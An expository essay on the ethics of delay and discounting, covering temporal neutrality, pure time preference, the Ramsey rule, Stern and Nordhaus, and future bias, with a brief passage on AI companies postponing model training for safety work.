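# The ethics of delay and the moral importance of timing

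## What can a delay change, and what would it mean for timing itself to matter?

The ethics of delay concerns the moral difference between acting sooner and acting later: whether a late benefit is worth less than an early one, whether a late harm is less bad, and who loses while others wait. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions in connection with prudence and duties to future generations. Economists face them whenever a government pays now for a dam or power station whose benefits arrive over decades. They also come up when someone holds back a medicine or a dangerous technology to learn more about it.

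The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". As Brink explains in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), the words "as such" limit this claim. Sidgwick accepted that a present good may deserve preference because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will have greater means or capacities for happiness by then. He denied only that being earlier or later, by itself, gives anyone a reason to care more or less. To judge whether he was right, we have to separate the date of an event from everything that tends to change along with it.

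### Two delays of six months

Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 people a month from a fatal disease, but its maker releases it in July instead of January. By July, 6,000 people it would have saved have died. Nothing else differs, since the treatment works no better in July than it would have in January, and everyone who falls ill from July onwards gets it either way. Those 6,000 deaths are the cost of delay, the general term for what is lost because an outcome comes later. Such losses include people who miss the outcome, enjoyment forgone and opportunities that close. We can count the deaths without taking a view on whether timing itself matters, because a patient who died in March never got the benefit at all.

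A delay can also leave the size of a benefit unchanged. Suppose a clinic gives each of 1,000 patients an injection that brings exactly one year of relief from chronic pain, but gives the injections in July instead of January. Every patient lives to have the full year of relief, and their total pain before and after it is the same as it would have been. If the injection were a permanent cure, each patient would lose six months of relief, so the benefit would be smaller as well as later. But because the relief lasts one year either way, the delay is a loss only if the date of a benefit matters in itself. Someone who discounts future well-being by 3% a year would value the July injections at about 98.5% of the January ones, while someone who doesn't discount it would value them equally.

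Delaying a harm can make things better. Suppose a poison leak would kill 1,000 people a month from January until inspectors seal it at the end of December. If it starts in July instead, 6,000 people who would have died survive, which everyone can welcome. But suppose a delay only moves a painful hour from January to July for the same patients, with no extra dread while they wait and no chance of escaping it. Someone who gives later well-being less weight has to call this a slight improvement, because they discount the later pain by the same 1.5% as the late relief. The blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) describes Proximus, an extreme case imagined by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Proximus cares so much more about the near future that he would choose intense pain later over mild pain now. The usual name for his attitude is near bias.

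### Five things a delay can change

Most real delays change several of these at once:

- the date of the outcome
- whether it happens at all
- how large it is
- who receives it
- what people know when they act

The late injections changed only the date, while the late treatment also changed whether 6,000 patients received anything. Delays that change only the date are rare, and much confusion comes from attributing to the date the effects of one of the other four changes.

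People often give less weight to effects in the distant future because forecasts of whether they will happen often fail. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) agrees that we should discount predictions that are more likely to be false, but he points out that doubt does not grow by a steady percentage each year. Many predictions become more likely to be true the further ahead they reach. For example, a given bridge is more likely to have fallen down by 2300 than by 2030. The discount should therefore depend on how improbable an effect is, and the date is only a rough guide to that.

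Delay can change how much good a sum of money does. Money received next year can be invested and grow larger than the same sum received ten years later. A given sum also does less good for richer people, and our successors may be richer than we are. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, thinks that much of the apparent disagreement between economists and philosophers arises because economists typically discount commodities, the things that people buy and sell, while philosophers have well-being in mind. It is consistent to discount commodities without discounting well-being. Parfit gives the example of countryside that a new airport would destroy. Nobody can reinvest the pleasure of a walk there, so the argument from investment gives no reason to count next year's walks for more than those of a later year.

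How a delay changes the total value of a civilisation's history depends on what ends that history. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats history as a curve of value over time and asks how the area under it changes when the curve shifts earlier or later. Suppose history has four periods worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, 10 in all, and progress stalls for one period at the start. If an outside event, such as the sun burning out, ends history on a fixed date, the periods are now worth 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the total falls to 7. The loss is the difference in value between the last period and the first. If progress itself causes the end, say through a lethal invention, the stall delays the end too. The periods are then worth 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the total rises to 11, a gain equal to one extra period at the starting level. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) likens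 the opposite change, where everything including the end comes sooner, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs earlier but hears one fewer. The same delay can therefore lower or raise the total, and someone with no preference about dates could still care a great deal which it does.

Delay also changes who receives a benefit. Over six months, some patients die and others fall ill. Over generations, delay can change who exists at all. Broome represents a policy's results as a grid of times and possible people, with each square showing a person's well-being at a given time. In his illustration, he compares controlling greenhouse gases with carrying on as usual. Control leaves people worse off in the near future but later leads to more people, who are better off and live longer. Some of them would never exist under the other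 policy. Bostrom (2003) explains in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that any action with a significant effect on the future will very likely lead to different sperm fertilising different eggs, and so to a different set of people. This makes it hard to say whom a long delay has made worse off.

The last item on the list is knowledge. If the maker of the treatment had used the six months to run a trial, and the trial had revealed a fatal side effect, we would have to weigh the lives saved by that discovery against the 6,000 deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes between using a wait to make a risky technology safer and using it to learn how safe the technology already is. Learning this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on it.

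### Moving only the date

To test whether timing matters in itself, we can change the date of an outcome while holding the other four things on the list fixed. If the outcome becomes better or worse, then it does. Otherwise, timing matters only through its effects, which may still be enormous.

Parfit's argument about compensation shows how easily we can overlook what else a delay changes. If a policy risks causing genetic deformities, and the government intends to pay each affected child a large sum, a deformity twenty years away is cheaper to provide for than one next year, because a small deposit made now will grow in the meantime. This is a reason to worry less about the later bill, but not to think that the later deformity matters less to the child who has it. If the government is never going to pay, the lower cost is irrelevant. Parfit concludes that "A mere difference in timing is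 in itself morally neutral".

That verdict is called temporal neutrality, the view that when a benefit or harm occurs makes no difference, in itself, to how much it matters. Brink's everyday example is preventive dental care, where a person accepts some unpleasantness now for a greater good later. He adds a refinement that the simple test can miss. Some philosophers think that a life in which misfortune comes first and success afterwards is better than one with the same contents in reverse order. On that view, moving a success to a later year improves the life as a whole. Brink counts this as compatible with neutrality, because the date matters through its effect on the value of the whole life. Refuting temporal neutrality therefore requires showing that people are right to care about the date even when the life as a whole is worth the same, not merely that they care about the order of events.

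The opposing attitude is pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later, with risk, growth and everything else held fixed. Ord's example is a person who prefers one treat now to two later. If she prefers this because she fears the later treats will never arrive, her preference is about risk instead. Whether pure time preference is ever justified is a separate dispute. Pure time preference is one part of the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which governments reduce the weight they give to future consumption in public decisions. The other parts reflect risk and growth, so a person can reject pure time preference and still use a positive rate.

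### Whose well-being counts

When a delay changes who exists, how bad it is depends on which of two views we take about the value of outcomes. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. On an impersonal view, well-being counts no matter who has it, including people who may or may not come to exist.

On both views, the late treatment is bad, because 6,000 actual patients die. The views differ when a delay changes who comes to exist. Suppose a new settlement is founded a century late, so that a million people who would have lived good lives there never exist and nobody takes their place. This is a vast loss on the impersonal view but no loss on the person-affecting view, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, said he was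 "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". One can also hold that both kinds of reason are real, and that failing to benefit a particular person is sometimes worse than failing to create the same amount of well-being in a new person.

Person-affecting views also differ in whom they cover. In 2003 Bostrom described a version that includes everyone alive now and everyone who will in fact come to exist. In his 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist. Waiting looks worse on the narrower version, because everyone it covers is ageing.

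### Risks of waiting and risks of going ahead

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, an asteroid could kill everyone, or civilisation could collapse and leave survivors who could never rebuild. Much of the recent writing on delay is about how long it is worth waiting to make such a catastrophe less likely.

Bostrom compares deciding when to release a new technology to deciding when to have a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack. This is background risk, the chance of death or catastrophe that continues while one waits. The operation carries a larger, one-off chance of death, which corresponds to launch risk, the chance that releasing the technology causes catastrophe. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, just as further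 safety work may lower launch risk. As a hypothetical example, if the disease kills 1% of such patients a month and the operation kills 10% today, waiting six months improves a patient's chances only if the operation's risk falls below about 4.4% by then. Even halving the risk to 5% would leave the patient slightly worse off than having the operation today.

Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or roughly 31 million in six months. Only the deaths that an earlier launch would have prevented count against delaying a technology, and nobody knows how many those are for a technology that does not exist yet.

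AI companies are now making decisions of this kind. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had postponed pre-training its next model, an early stage of building it, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the postponement gives the company six extra weeks for safety and security work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". He still regards stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), partly because he sees great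 benefits in AI and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. Two months earlier OpenAI had halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

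## Does well-being count for less because it comes later?

Economists usually separate pure time preference from the other parts of the social discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the underlying theory in 1928. The Ramsey rule is r = δ + ηg, where:

- r is the social discount rate, which applies to consumption
- δ (delta) is the yearly rate of pure time preference, which applies to well-being itself
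- g is the yearly growth of average consumption per person
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption does less good as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the good that an extra pound does them. If η is 2, it cuts that good to a quarter.

Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives the rule by finding the return at which the later gain in well-being just makes up for a sacrifice now. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 2 and δ is zero. People will be 2% richer next year, so an extra pound will do them about 4% less good. A project that costs £1 of consumption this year therefore has to return about £1.04 next year. If we add a δ of 1%, it has to return about £1.05. Only the last penny reflects a preference for earlier well-being. The other four are needed because a pound does more good for poorer people, which is also true among people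 living at the same time. If people were going to be poorer next year, g would be negative, which would be a reason to give later consumption more weight.

The chance of extinction is a further reason to discount. The rule has no separate symbol for it, so some economists include it in δ. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1% a year. Mogensen explains in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* that Stern rejected pure time preference and meant the 0.1% to cover only the risk that humanity dies out. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, so a benefit due in 100 years gets about 90% of its full weight. In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, Broome (1992) defines the pure rate for a future we are certain of and deals with uncertainty separately, so by his definition Stern's pure rate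 was zero.

A government's total discount rate reveals little about its choice of δ. Greaves lists the values used in British guidance from 2003 (δ of 1.5%, η of 1 and growth of 2%) and in a French report from 2005 (δ of zero, η of 2 and growth of 2%). These give total rates of 3.5% for Britain and 4% for France, so the French government discounted future consumption more steeply even though it had no pure time preference.

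The best-known dispute about discounting has the same structure. Stern's total rate was 1.4%, while the American economist William Nordhaus used 5% in 2008. £100 of climate damage a century from now counts as about £25 today at Stern's rate and less than £1 at Nordhaus's. Greaves traces their disagreement about how much to spend on cutting emissions almost entirely to this difference in rates. But δ accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them, and the rest comes from Nordhaus's higher figures for growth and η. Someone who accepts those higher figures could therefore reject pure time preference completely and still end up with a rate closer to Nordhaus's than to Stern's.

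### What a small rate does over centuries

Pure time preference makes little difference over a year or two, but it compounds, so even a low rate has huge effects over centuries. The table shows how many lives at a later date would count for as much as one life today.

| δ per year | Lives in 100 years | Lives in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
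| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion |

An official who applied a δ of 5% would have to prefer saving one person now to saving 10 billion people 500 years from now. Few people would defend that, but lower rates are harder to dismiss. At 0.5%, one life now is worth 12 lives in 2526, and it isn't obvious that common sense rules this out, so we need to look at the arguments.

### The case for a zero rate

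Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The idea, in Greaves's example, is that the value of curing someone's headache can't depend on the year if her psychology, her circumstances and what she deserves are the same. The time at which she lives, like the place, makes no difference to how bad the headache is.

Broome observes that Ramsey and most of his successors asserted more than they argued that well-being counts equally whenever it comes. Parfit, writing with the economist Tyler Cowen, mainly answered the opposing view. They argued that uncertain forecasts and returns on investment are not reasons to count well-being for less merely because it comes later.

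In environmental economics, David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya warned environmentalists that low discount rates encourage investment and fast growth, which may damage the environment so badly that future people end up worse off. Broome agrees that this could happen in practice, but only if the calculations leave out the damage. Giving future people's well-being more weight can't be bad for them if the calculations include everything that affects them.

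Cowen's positive argument starts from a principle that most economists accept, that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose a clinic can implant a frozen embryo in 2030 or in 2080. The resulting person would have a somewhat better life if born later, and nobody else is affected, so the principle implies that the later birth is better. But with a δ of 1%, the later life would have to contain about 64% more well-being to count as equally good. Pure time preference therefore leads us to prefer the earlier birth, even though it is worse for one person and better for nobody.

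Broome gives a similar argument but is unsure how much it proves. Someone who really thinks later well-being is worth less will say she prefers the earlier birth for exactly that reason, and will give up the principle. Broome compares the case with a neighbour who moves to India and is just as well off there. If we care less about distant people, we have to count her move as a loss, even though it harms nobody. I find it hard to see who could complain about the later birth or the move to India, but Broome suspends judgement because he isn't sure the principle has an independent defence strong enough to persuade someone committed to discounting later well-being.

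The philosopher John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. They would have no more reason to discount the future from today's standpoint than to discount today from the future's standpoint, so they would agree to neither. Broome thinks this argument fails because, if every generation applies the same constant rate to the whole of history, their discounts don't conflict. Every generation agrees that a life in 1900 outweighs one in 2000, which outweighs one in 2100.

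But this way of saving pure time preference has the strange consequence that we would have to care more about our ancestors than about ourselves. Broome's example is Shakespeare, who seems to have thought literary immortality a great benefit to an author. If he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his fame. At a discount rate of 1% a year, his well-being would count for about 59 times as much as ours.

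Discounters can avoid this by discounting only the future and giving the past and present equal weight, but then they will disagree with their successors. Suppose officials in 2030 can either spare 100 people a serious illness in 2050 or spare 150 people the same illness in 2100. At 1% a year, the 150 later cases count for only as much as 91 of the earlier ones, so the officials help the 100. Officials in 2100 will count all the cases equally and think the choice was wrong, even though they have learned nothing new about it. The officials in 2030 could have predicted this. Greaves notes that this kind of inconsistency leads only to foreseeable regret, which is arguably less serious than making a plan while knowing that one will later try to undo it. It is still awkward for anyone who claims that the earlier cases really were more important, not just more important to people in 2030.

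### Would a zero rate demand too much saving?

Many economists reject a zero rate because it seems to require too much of people now. Suppose the money that would save one life today could be invested to save two lives in twenty years. If all lives count equally, we should invest it. In twenty years, the same reasoning may apply again. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under certain assumptions, people with no pure time preference ought to save at least two thirds of their income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

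A simplified model shows where such figures come from. Suppose all income is the return on capital, and consumption grows only because people save. Growth, g, then equals the share of income saved, s, multiplied by the return on investment, r. When people save the right amount, that return equals the discount rate in the Ramsey rule. If δ is zero, the rule becomes r = ηg, or r = η × s × r, so s = 1/η. People should then save two thirds of their income if η is 1.5, and one third if η is 3.

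Pure time preference is therefore only one way to reduce the required saving, and in this model not a very effective one. If the return on investment is 5% and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1.5% lowers the required saving from 67% of income to 47%. Doubling η to 3 instead lowers it to 33%, without giving later well-being any less weight. Greaves reports that several economists have responded to Arrow in this way, and others have pointed out that technical progress, which makes people richer without any saving, reduces the sacrifice further.

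Raising η also fits the reason the result is troubling. Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it would require rich people to give most of their wealth to the poor, but Arrow's savers would give up most of their income for people who will be richer than they are. If that seems perverse, the natural explanation is that an extra pound does much less good for richer people, which is what a high η means.

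But economists can't choose η simply because it gives a comfortable answer. Greaves cites an estimate of 2 to 4 from people's insurance decisions, which in the simple model would require people to save between a quarter and a half of their income, but she warns that people's behaviour doesn't settle which figure we ought to use. With an η of 1, which many economists favour, the model implies that people should save everything, so Arrow's worry has force against that combination of values.

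Parfit's reply works for any value of η. If there is a limit to the sacrifice that anyone can reasonably expect of a generation, we should write that limit directly into our principles. Broome suggests a special penalty for any outcome in which a generation falls below some minimum level of well-being. This protects present and later generations equally. A discount rate is a poor substitute, since it would let us impose terrible sacrifices on people in 2500 to spare ourselves minor ones.

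One can also accept that future well-being matters just as much as present well-being while denying that we must always do the most good. Parents may spend money on their children's birthdays that would do more good elsewhere, and they don't have to believe that other children's happiness matters less to justify it. Arrow's objection then counts against a very demanding view of our duties, not against valuing well-being equally at all times.

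### Do we owe more to the generations closest to us?

Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. The next generation is our children, the one after that is our grandchildren, and so on, with the relationship weakening each time. Perhaps we may therefore give each generation a little less weight than the one before. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that has "some traction".

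Parfit accepted that it could justify some discounting, but he set two limits:

- The discount has to stop somewhere. We owe some concern even to complete strangers, and we shouldn't care less about our own descendants than about strangers. A constant rate would eventually reduce our descendants' weight almost to nothing.
- The discount shouldn't apply to grave harms. If the American government knew that fallout from a nuclear test would kill several people, it would be wrong to move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Parfit thought we should say the same about deaths in the distant future.

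Broome found this convincing and concluded that the pure rate for serious harms should be zero. Mogensen disagrees. In a well-known thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Many people who think this is permissible change their minds if the one is the bystander's child. Mogensen concludes that special relationships do affect the ethics of causing death. He also points out that long-term policies change who is born, which makes it hard to say that they harm any particular person.

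The trolley case is less damaging to Parfit than it looks. It shows that someone may have stronger reasons not to kill their own child than not to kill a stranger, but Parfit needs only the claim that our reasons not to kill strangers are very strong. A father who sent a trolley towards a stranger to spare his child a broken arm would do something terrible. Governments that discount future deaths often weigh them against much smaller benefits to people now.

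Mogensen largely agrees with Parfit that the discount has to stop, and he accepts that the rate must decline over time. Economists usually object that a declining rate leads to inconsistent plans. He replies that we can expect consistency from one person, but not from a series of generations of different people with different loyalties. This seems right to me, and it also weakens the complaint about officials in 2030 and 2100. If what people ought to prefer depends on who their relatives are, their successors will naturally have different preferences.

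He then raises three difficulties of his own. At a δ of 1.5%, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Anyone who justifies that rate by kinship ought also to value one relative above 1,710 living strangers, which he finds excessive. Kinship also gives us no reason to discount the well-being of people who aren't our descendants. A Norwegian choosing between helping Bangladeshis now and helping them in a century, for example, is probably unrelated to both groups. Finally, since everyone has different relatives, a government could not use a single rate for everybody.

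Mogensen's solution is to consider humanity as a whole. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the parents can save only two of them, by working together. Neither parent has any special reason to save the other's child rather than the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, he suggests, everyone alive today may together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones, even though no individual is related to everyone in it. This deals with the second and third difficulties, because all future people will be descendants of people alive now.

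The first difficulty remains. If we had found human beings on another planet, they would have been strangers to humanity as a whole, yet we wouldn't think it right to value one of ourselves above thousands of them. Mogensen thinks it plausible that the weight of future people's well-being should never fall below 1/500 of our own. At a constant discount rate of 1.5%, it would fall below that after about 417 years. So even on his view, a large enough future population could outweigh everyone alive today, and he acknowledges that his argument doesn't spare us from having to make large sacrifices.

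It is also unclear whether this is pure time preference. Mogensen acknowledges that relatedness is what matters on this view, and that the date only tracks it. If a couple's frozen embryo is implanted in 2130 instead of 2030, the child will still be theirs, and kinship gives them no reason to care less about it. The argument may justify using a positive number in the Ramsey rule for some purposes, but it does not support the idea that well-being matters less because it comes later.

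### What endless futures prove

Other arguments for discounting are mathematical. If history never ends, undiscounted well-being may add up to infinity under every policy, in which case the totals can't be used to compare policies. A constant positive δ keeps the totals finite as long as well-being in each period stays below some fixed maximum.

Infinite totals don't always prevent comparison. A history with 2 units of well-being in every period is clearly better than one with 1 unit in every period, even though both totals are infinite. The trouble starts with pairs such as these:

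- A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The streams A (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and B (0, 1, 0, 1, …) contain the same amounts in a different order, so someone who is neutral about dates may want to call them equally good. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used a condition called stationarity, which implies that two equally good streams remain equally good when we add the same opening period to both. If we add a 0 to the front of each, A becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is B, and B becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is A without its first unit of well-being. If A and B are equally good, these new streams must be too, so A is no better than A without its first unit. That can't be right, so we have to give up either stationarity or the judgement that A and B are equally good. Koopmans derived discounting at a constant rate from a set of conditions that includes stationarity, but Broome sees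 no particular appeal in stationarity.

Peter Diamond, another economist, proved a result that doesn't need stationarity. He showed that no complete ranking of endless streams can meet all three of the following conditions:

- Improving one period without making any other worse always makes a stream better.
- Swapping the amounts in two periods makes no difference.
- The ranking is continuous, which means roughly that streams very close to each other have neighbouring places in it.

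Diamond measured how close two streams are by the largest difference between them in any single period. Suppose one stream has half a unit of well-being in the first period and nothing afterwards, while another has a thousandth of a unit in each of the first 1,000 periods and nothing afterwards. The second contains a whole unit, so anyone who adds up well-being will think it better. But it never differs from a stream of zeros by more than a thousandth. Spreading the same unit over ever more periods brings the stream as close to zeros as we like, so a continuous ranking must eventually place it below the half unit.

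Broome, from whom I adapted this illustration, blames the continuity condition, and I think he is right. By Diamond's measure, a tiny loss to one generation and the same loss to each of a billion generations are equally small changes. Someone who thinks small losses add up has no reason to accept this, and Diamond gave no defence of it. Greaves reports that the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson later showed that a complete and neutral ranking is possible with a different notion of continuity.

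An endless future can also leave us with no best choice. Suppose each generation gains 10 units of well-being by using up oil and minerals at a certain speed. If it used them half as fast, it would gain 6 units, but twice as many generations would benefit, so the total would be higher. If halving the speed always raises the total, it is always better to slow down, but never using the resources would help nobody. Broome takes this to be a real difficulty with infinite futures, not a sign that neutrality is mistaken. We may sometimes have to settle for an option that is good enough.

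Even if we accepted these arguments, they would justify very little discounting. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that any positive δ, however small, solves the mathematical problem. Greaves's example is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which would make no detectable difference to any decision about the next billion years.

### Should governments copy their citizens' impatience?

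People often care less about their own later well-being. Some economists conclude that democratic governments should respect this preference and discount future well-being at the same rate. But even if such impatience is reasonable within a single life, that doesn't show that people may discount the well-being of others. A man who smokes because he doesn't much care about his health at 70 is risking his own life, but that gives him no right to take the same risk with his great-grandchildren's lives. Future people will bear the results of long-term policies, and they can't vote or lend money, so neither elections nor interest rates reflect what they want.

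Interest rates and returns on investment are still relevant to whether a project is better than investing the money elsewhere, which Greaves distinguishes from whether it is better than consuming the money now. A flood barrier that returns 4% a year might be worth building if the alternative is a tax cut that people would spend, but a poor choice if the same money could build a hospital that returns 8%. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, recommend rates averaging about 8% for advanced countries and 10% for healthy developing ones. They base these figures on the productivity of capital, so the figures are relevant to choosing between investments but don't measure the value of later lives.

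### What the experts recommend

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked specialists what values governments should use in discounting. In 2014 they asked 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000 to imagine advising an international organisation on projects that affect several generations. The respondents gave separate figures for δ, η, growth and the overall social discount rate, all for periods of more than 100 years. The researchers received 185 sets of numerical answers, a response rate of about 30%, and found no systematic bias from those who didn't reply.

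Of the 180 experts who gave a figure for δ, more chose zero than any other number. But the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. Only 38% gave an answer between zero and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues say they therefore can't confirm a 2014 claim by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that there is a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero rate. We should treat the exact figures with caution, since some respondents may have included the risk of extinction in δ, as Stern did.

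The experts agreed more about the overall rate. The median was 2%, and more than three quarters found 2% acceptable. Most hadn't used the Ramsey rule to reach their answer. When the researchers put each expert's own figures into the rule, the median result was 3%. Many respondents commented that the simple rule leaves out important things, such as uncertainty about growth and the rising value of the natural environment as it becomes scarcer, both of which are reasons for a lower rate.

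The same team later put the questions to philosophers. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and Freeman report strong support among them for the same 2%. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. We can also infer little about pure time preference from agreement on 2%. A philosopher with a δ of zero and an economist with a δ of 1% can both arrive at 2% if they have different views about growth or η.

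The American economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone torn between a δ of zero and a δ of 2% should average the weights that the rates produce, rather than average the rates to get 1%. Well-being 500 years from now has its full weight at a rate of zero and about 1/20,000 of that weight at 2%. The average is almost exactly one half, which is what a constant rate of 0.14% would produce. The further ahead we look, the closer the effective rate gets to the lowest rate we take seriously. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) applies this reasoning to differences between people, using estimates of the time preferences of 79,273 individuals in 76 countries, and finds that doing so greatly increases the estimated cost of carbon emissions.

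This way of averaging assumes that a unit of well-being today is worth the same whichever rate is correct. If we instead assume that a unit in 500 years is worth the same under both rates, a unit today is worth 20,000 times as much if the 2% rate is correct, and the higher rate dominates the average. The French economist Christian Gollier made a parallel point about Weitzman's method for valuing projects. Uncertainty about δ therefore favours the distant future only if there is some reason to take the present as the fixed point. Greaves notes that neither method is obviously inferior to the other.

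## Is a pain ahead worse than a pain behind, and is it better to postpone it?

Even people who give every generation's well-being equal weight are rarely neutral about time in their own lives. In a well-known example of Parfit's, a man wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The surgery is safe but very painful, because he has to cooperate with the surgeon and so can't have an anaesthetic. Afterwards, a drug removes patients' memories of the last few hours. The nurse knows only that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. According to Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered the ten hours, and he expected most people to feel the same.

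The patient is hoping for a life that contains nine more hours of pain. He shows future bias, which Hare (2013), in *Time*, defines as preferring, other things being equal, that bad things be in the past and good things in the future. Near bias, which Proximus has to an extreme degree, concerns only future events. Someone with near bias is glad to hear that her operation will take place next year instead of next week, while someone with future bias is glad to hear that it took place yesterday.

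Philosophers have tended to condemn near bias and accept future bias, but the usual reason for condemning near bias seems to apply to future bias too. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes Rawls, who agreed with Sidgwick that rationality implies "an impartial concern for all parts of our life". Taken literally, this includes the past. So either the patient is wrong to be relieved that the pain is over, or we need a reason to limit the principle to the future.

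### Getting pain over with

Near bias can lead people to postpone the same pain again and again. Suppose a woman gives pain a year away half the weight of pain today. She would rather have 90 minutes of painful dentistry next year than 60 minutes now, because the 90 minutes count for only 45. If she gets a similar choice next year, she will put off the 90 minutes and accept 135 minutes the year after. Each postponement seems better to her at the time, but it increases the total pain she faces.

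Postponing pain can also be sensible. Parfit (1984) imagines a treatment that will be half as painful in a year, when the hospital has new equipment. Someone neutral about time would wait, because waiting halves the pain. The woman with near bias would care only a quarter as much about the later treatment, because her bias halves her concern again, but this second halving gives her no further reason to wait.

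Many people do the opposite, getting unpleasant things over with early and saving pleasant ones for later. On his tenth birthday, Parfit decided that from then on he would eat the marzipan, the best part of the cake, last. People with such habits may still have a near bias. Parfit suggests that we also want our pains behind us and our pleasures ahead of us, and that this can outweigh our wish to have pleasures soon and pains late.

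Dread is another reason to have pain sooner, and a neutral person can accept it. If a patient will dread an operation until it happens, postponing it from next week to a year from now adds 51 weeks of dread. Some people accept more pain to avoid waiting. In a 2006 experiment by the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and his colleagues, some volunteers chose a stronger electric shock soon over a weaker one later.

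Dread may also explain why people discount future losses less than future gains. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting*, by Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, reports six studies that measured the emotions of 1,077 participants as they anticipated or remembered an event. The gap in discounting between gains and losses was larger for future events than for past ones, and the researchers linked this to the participants' emotions. They suggest that dread is stronger than pleasant anticipation, which makes a future loss seem more important.

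*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tests whether people prefer pains to be past because anticipating an event affects them more than remembering it, and concludes that this at most partly explains some people's preferences some of the time. If dread fully explained future bias, the hospital patient's relief would be easy to defend, since he would be avoiding a real harm, but a few hours of dread would have to be extraordinarily bad to outweigh nine hours of surgery.

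### Can future bias make someone worse off?

In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty (2011) describes a patient whose future bias leads her to choose more pain for no benefit, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. On Monday she learns that she will have one of two equally likely courses of surgery. She will forget each operation for several days afterwards. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each works only if she takes it on the day it is offered.

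| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Surgery on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Effect of Monday's pill on Thursday's pain | 29 minutes less | 31 minutes more |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill on Thursday's pain | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Effect of both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

The patient is averse to risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to bring the worst outcome closer to the best one. People who buy fire insurance make a similar trade with money. On Monday, the early course would mean five hours of pain and the other would mean three. The first pill narrows the gap from two hours to one and adds only a minute of pain on average, so she takes it.

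By Wednesday her preferences have reversed, and she hopes she is on the early course. If she is, the four-hour operation is over and she has 31 minutes of pain left. If she is on the late course, she has three hours and 31 minutes ahead of her. The second pill narrows this gap by an hour without raising the average, so she takes it too. She ends up with one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill, whichever course she is on. Someone who still cares a good deal about past pain might refuse the second pill, but longer operations could lead her to take it too.

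She can foresee all this on Monday and still not escape, because at each step she prefers to take the pill on offer whatever she does about the other one. She could escape if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. Perhaps her problem is a lack of self-control and her preferences are fine. Dougherty replies that the same excuse would work for someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate. She too will pay for a series of trades that brings her back to where she started, and most philosophers think her preferences are irrational.

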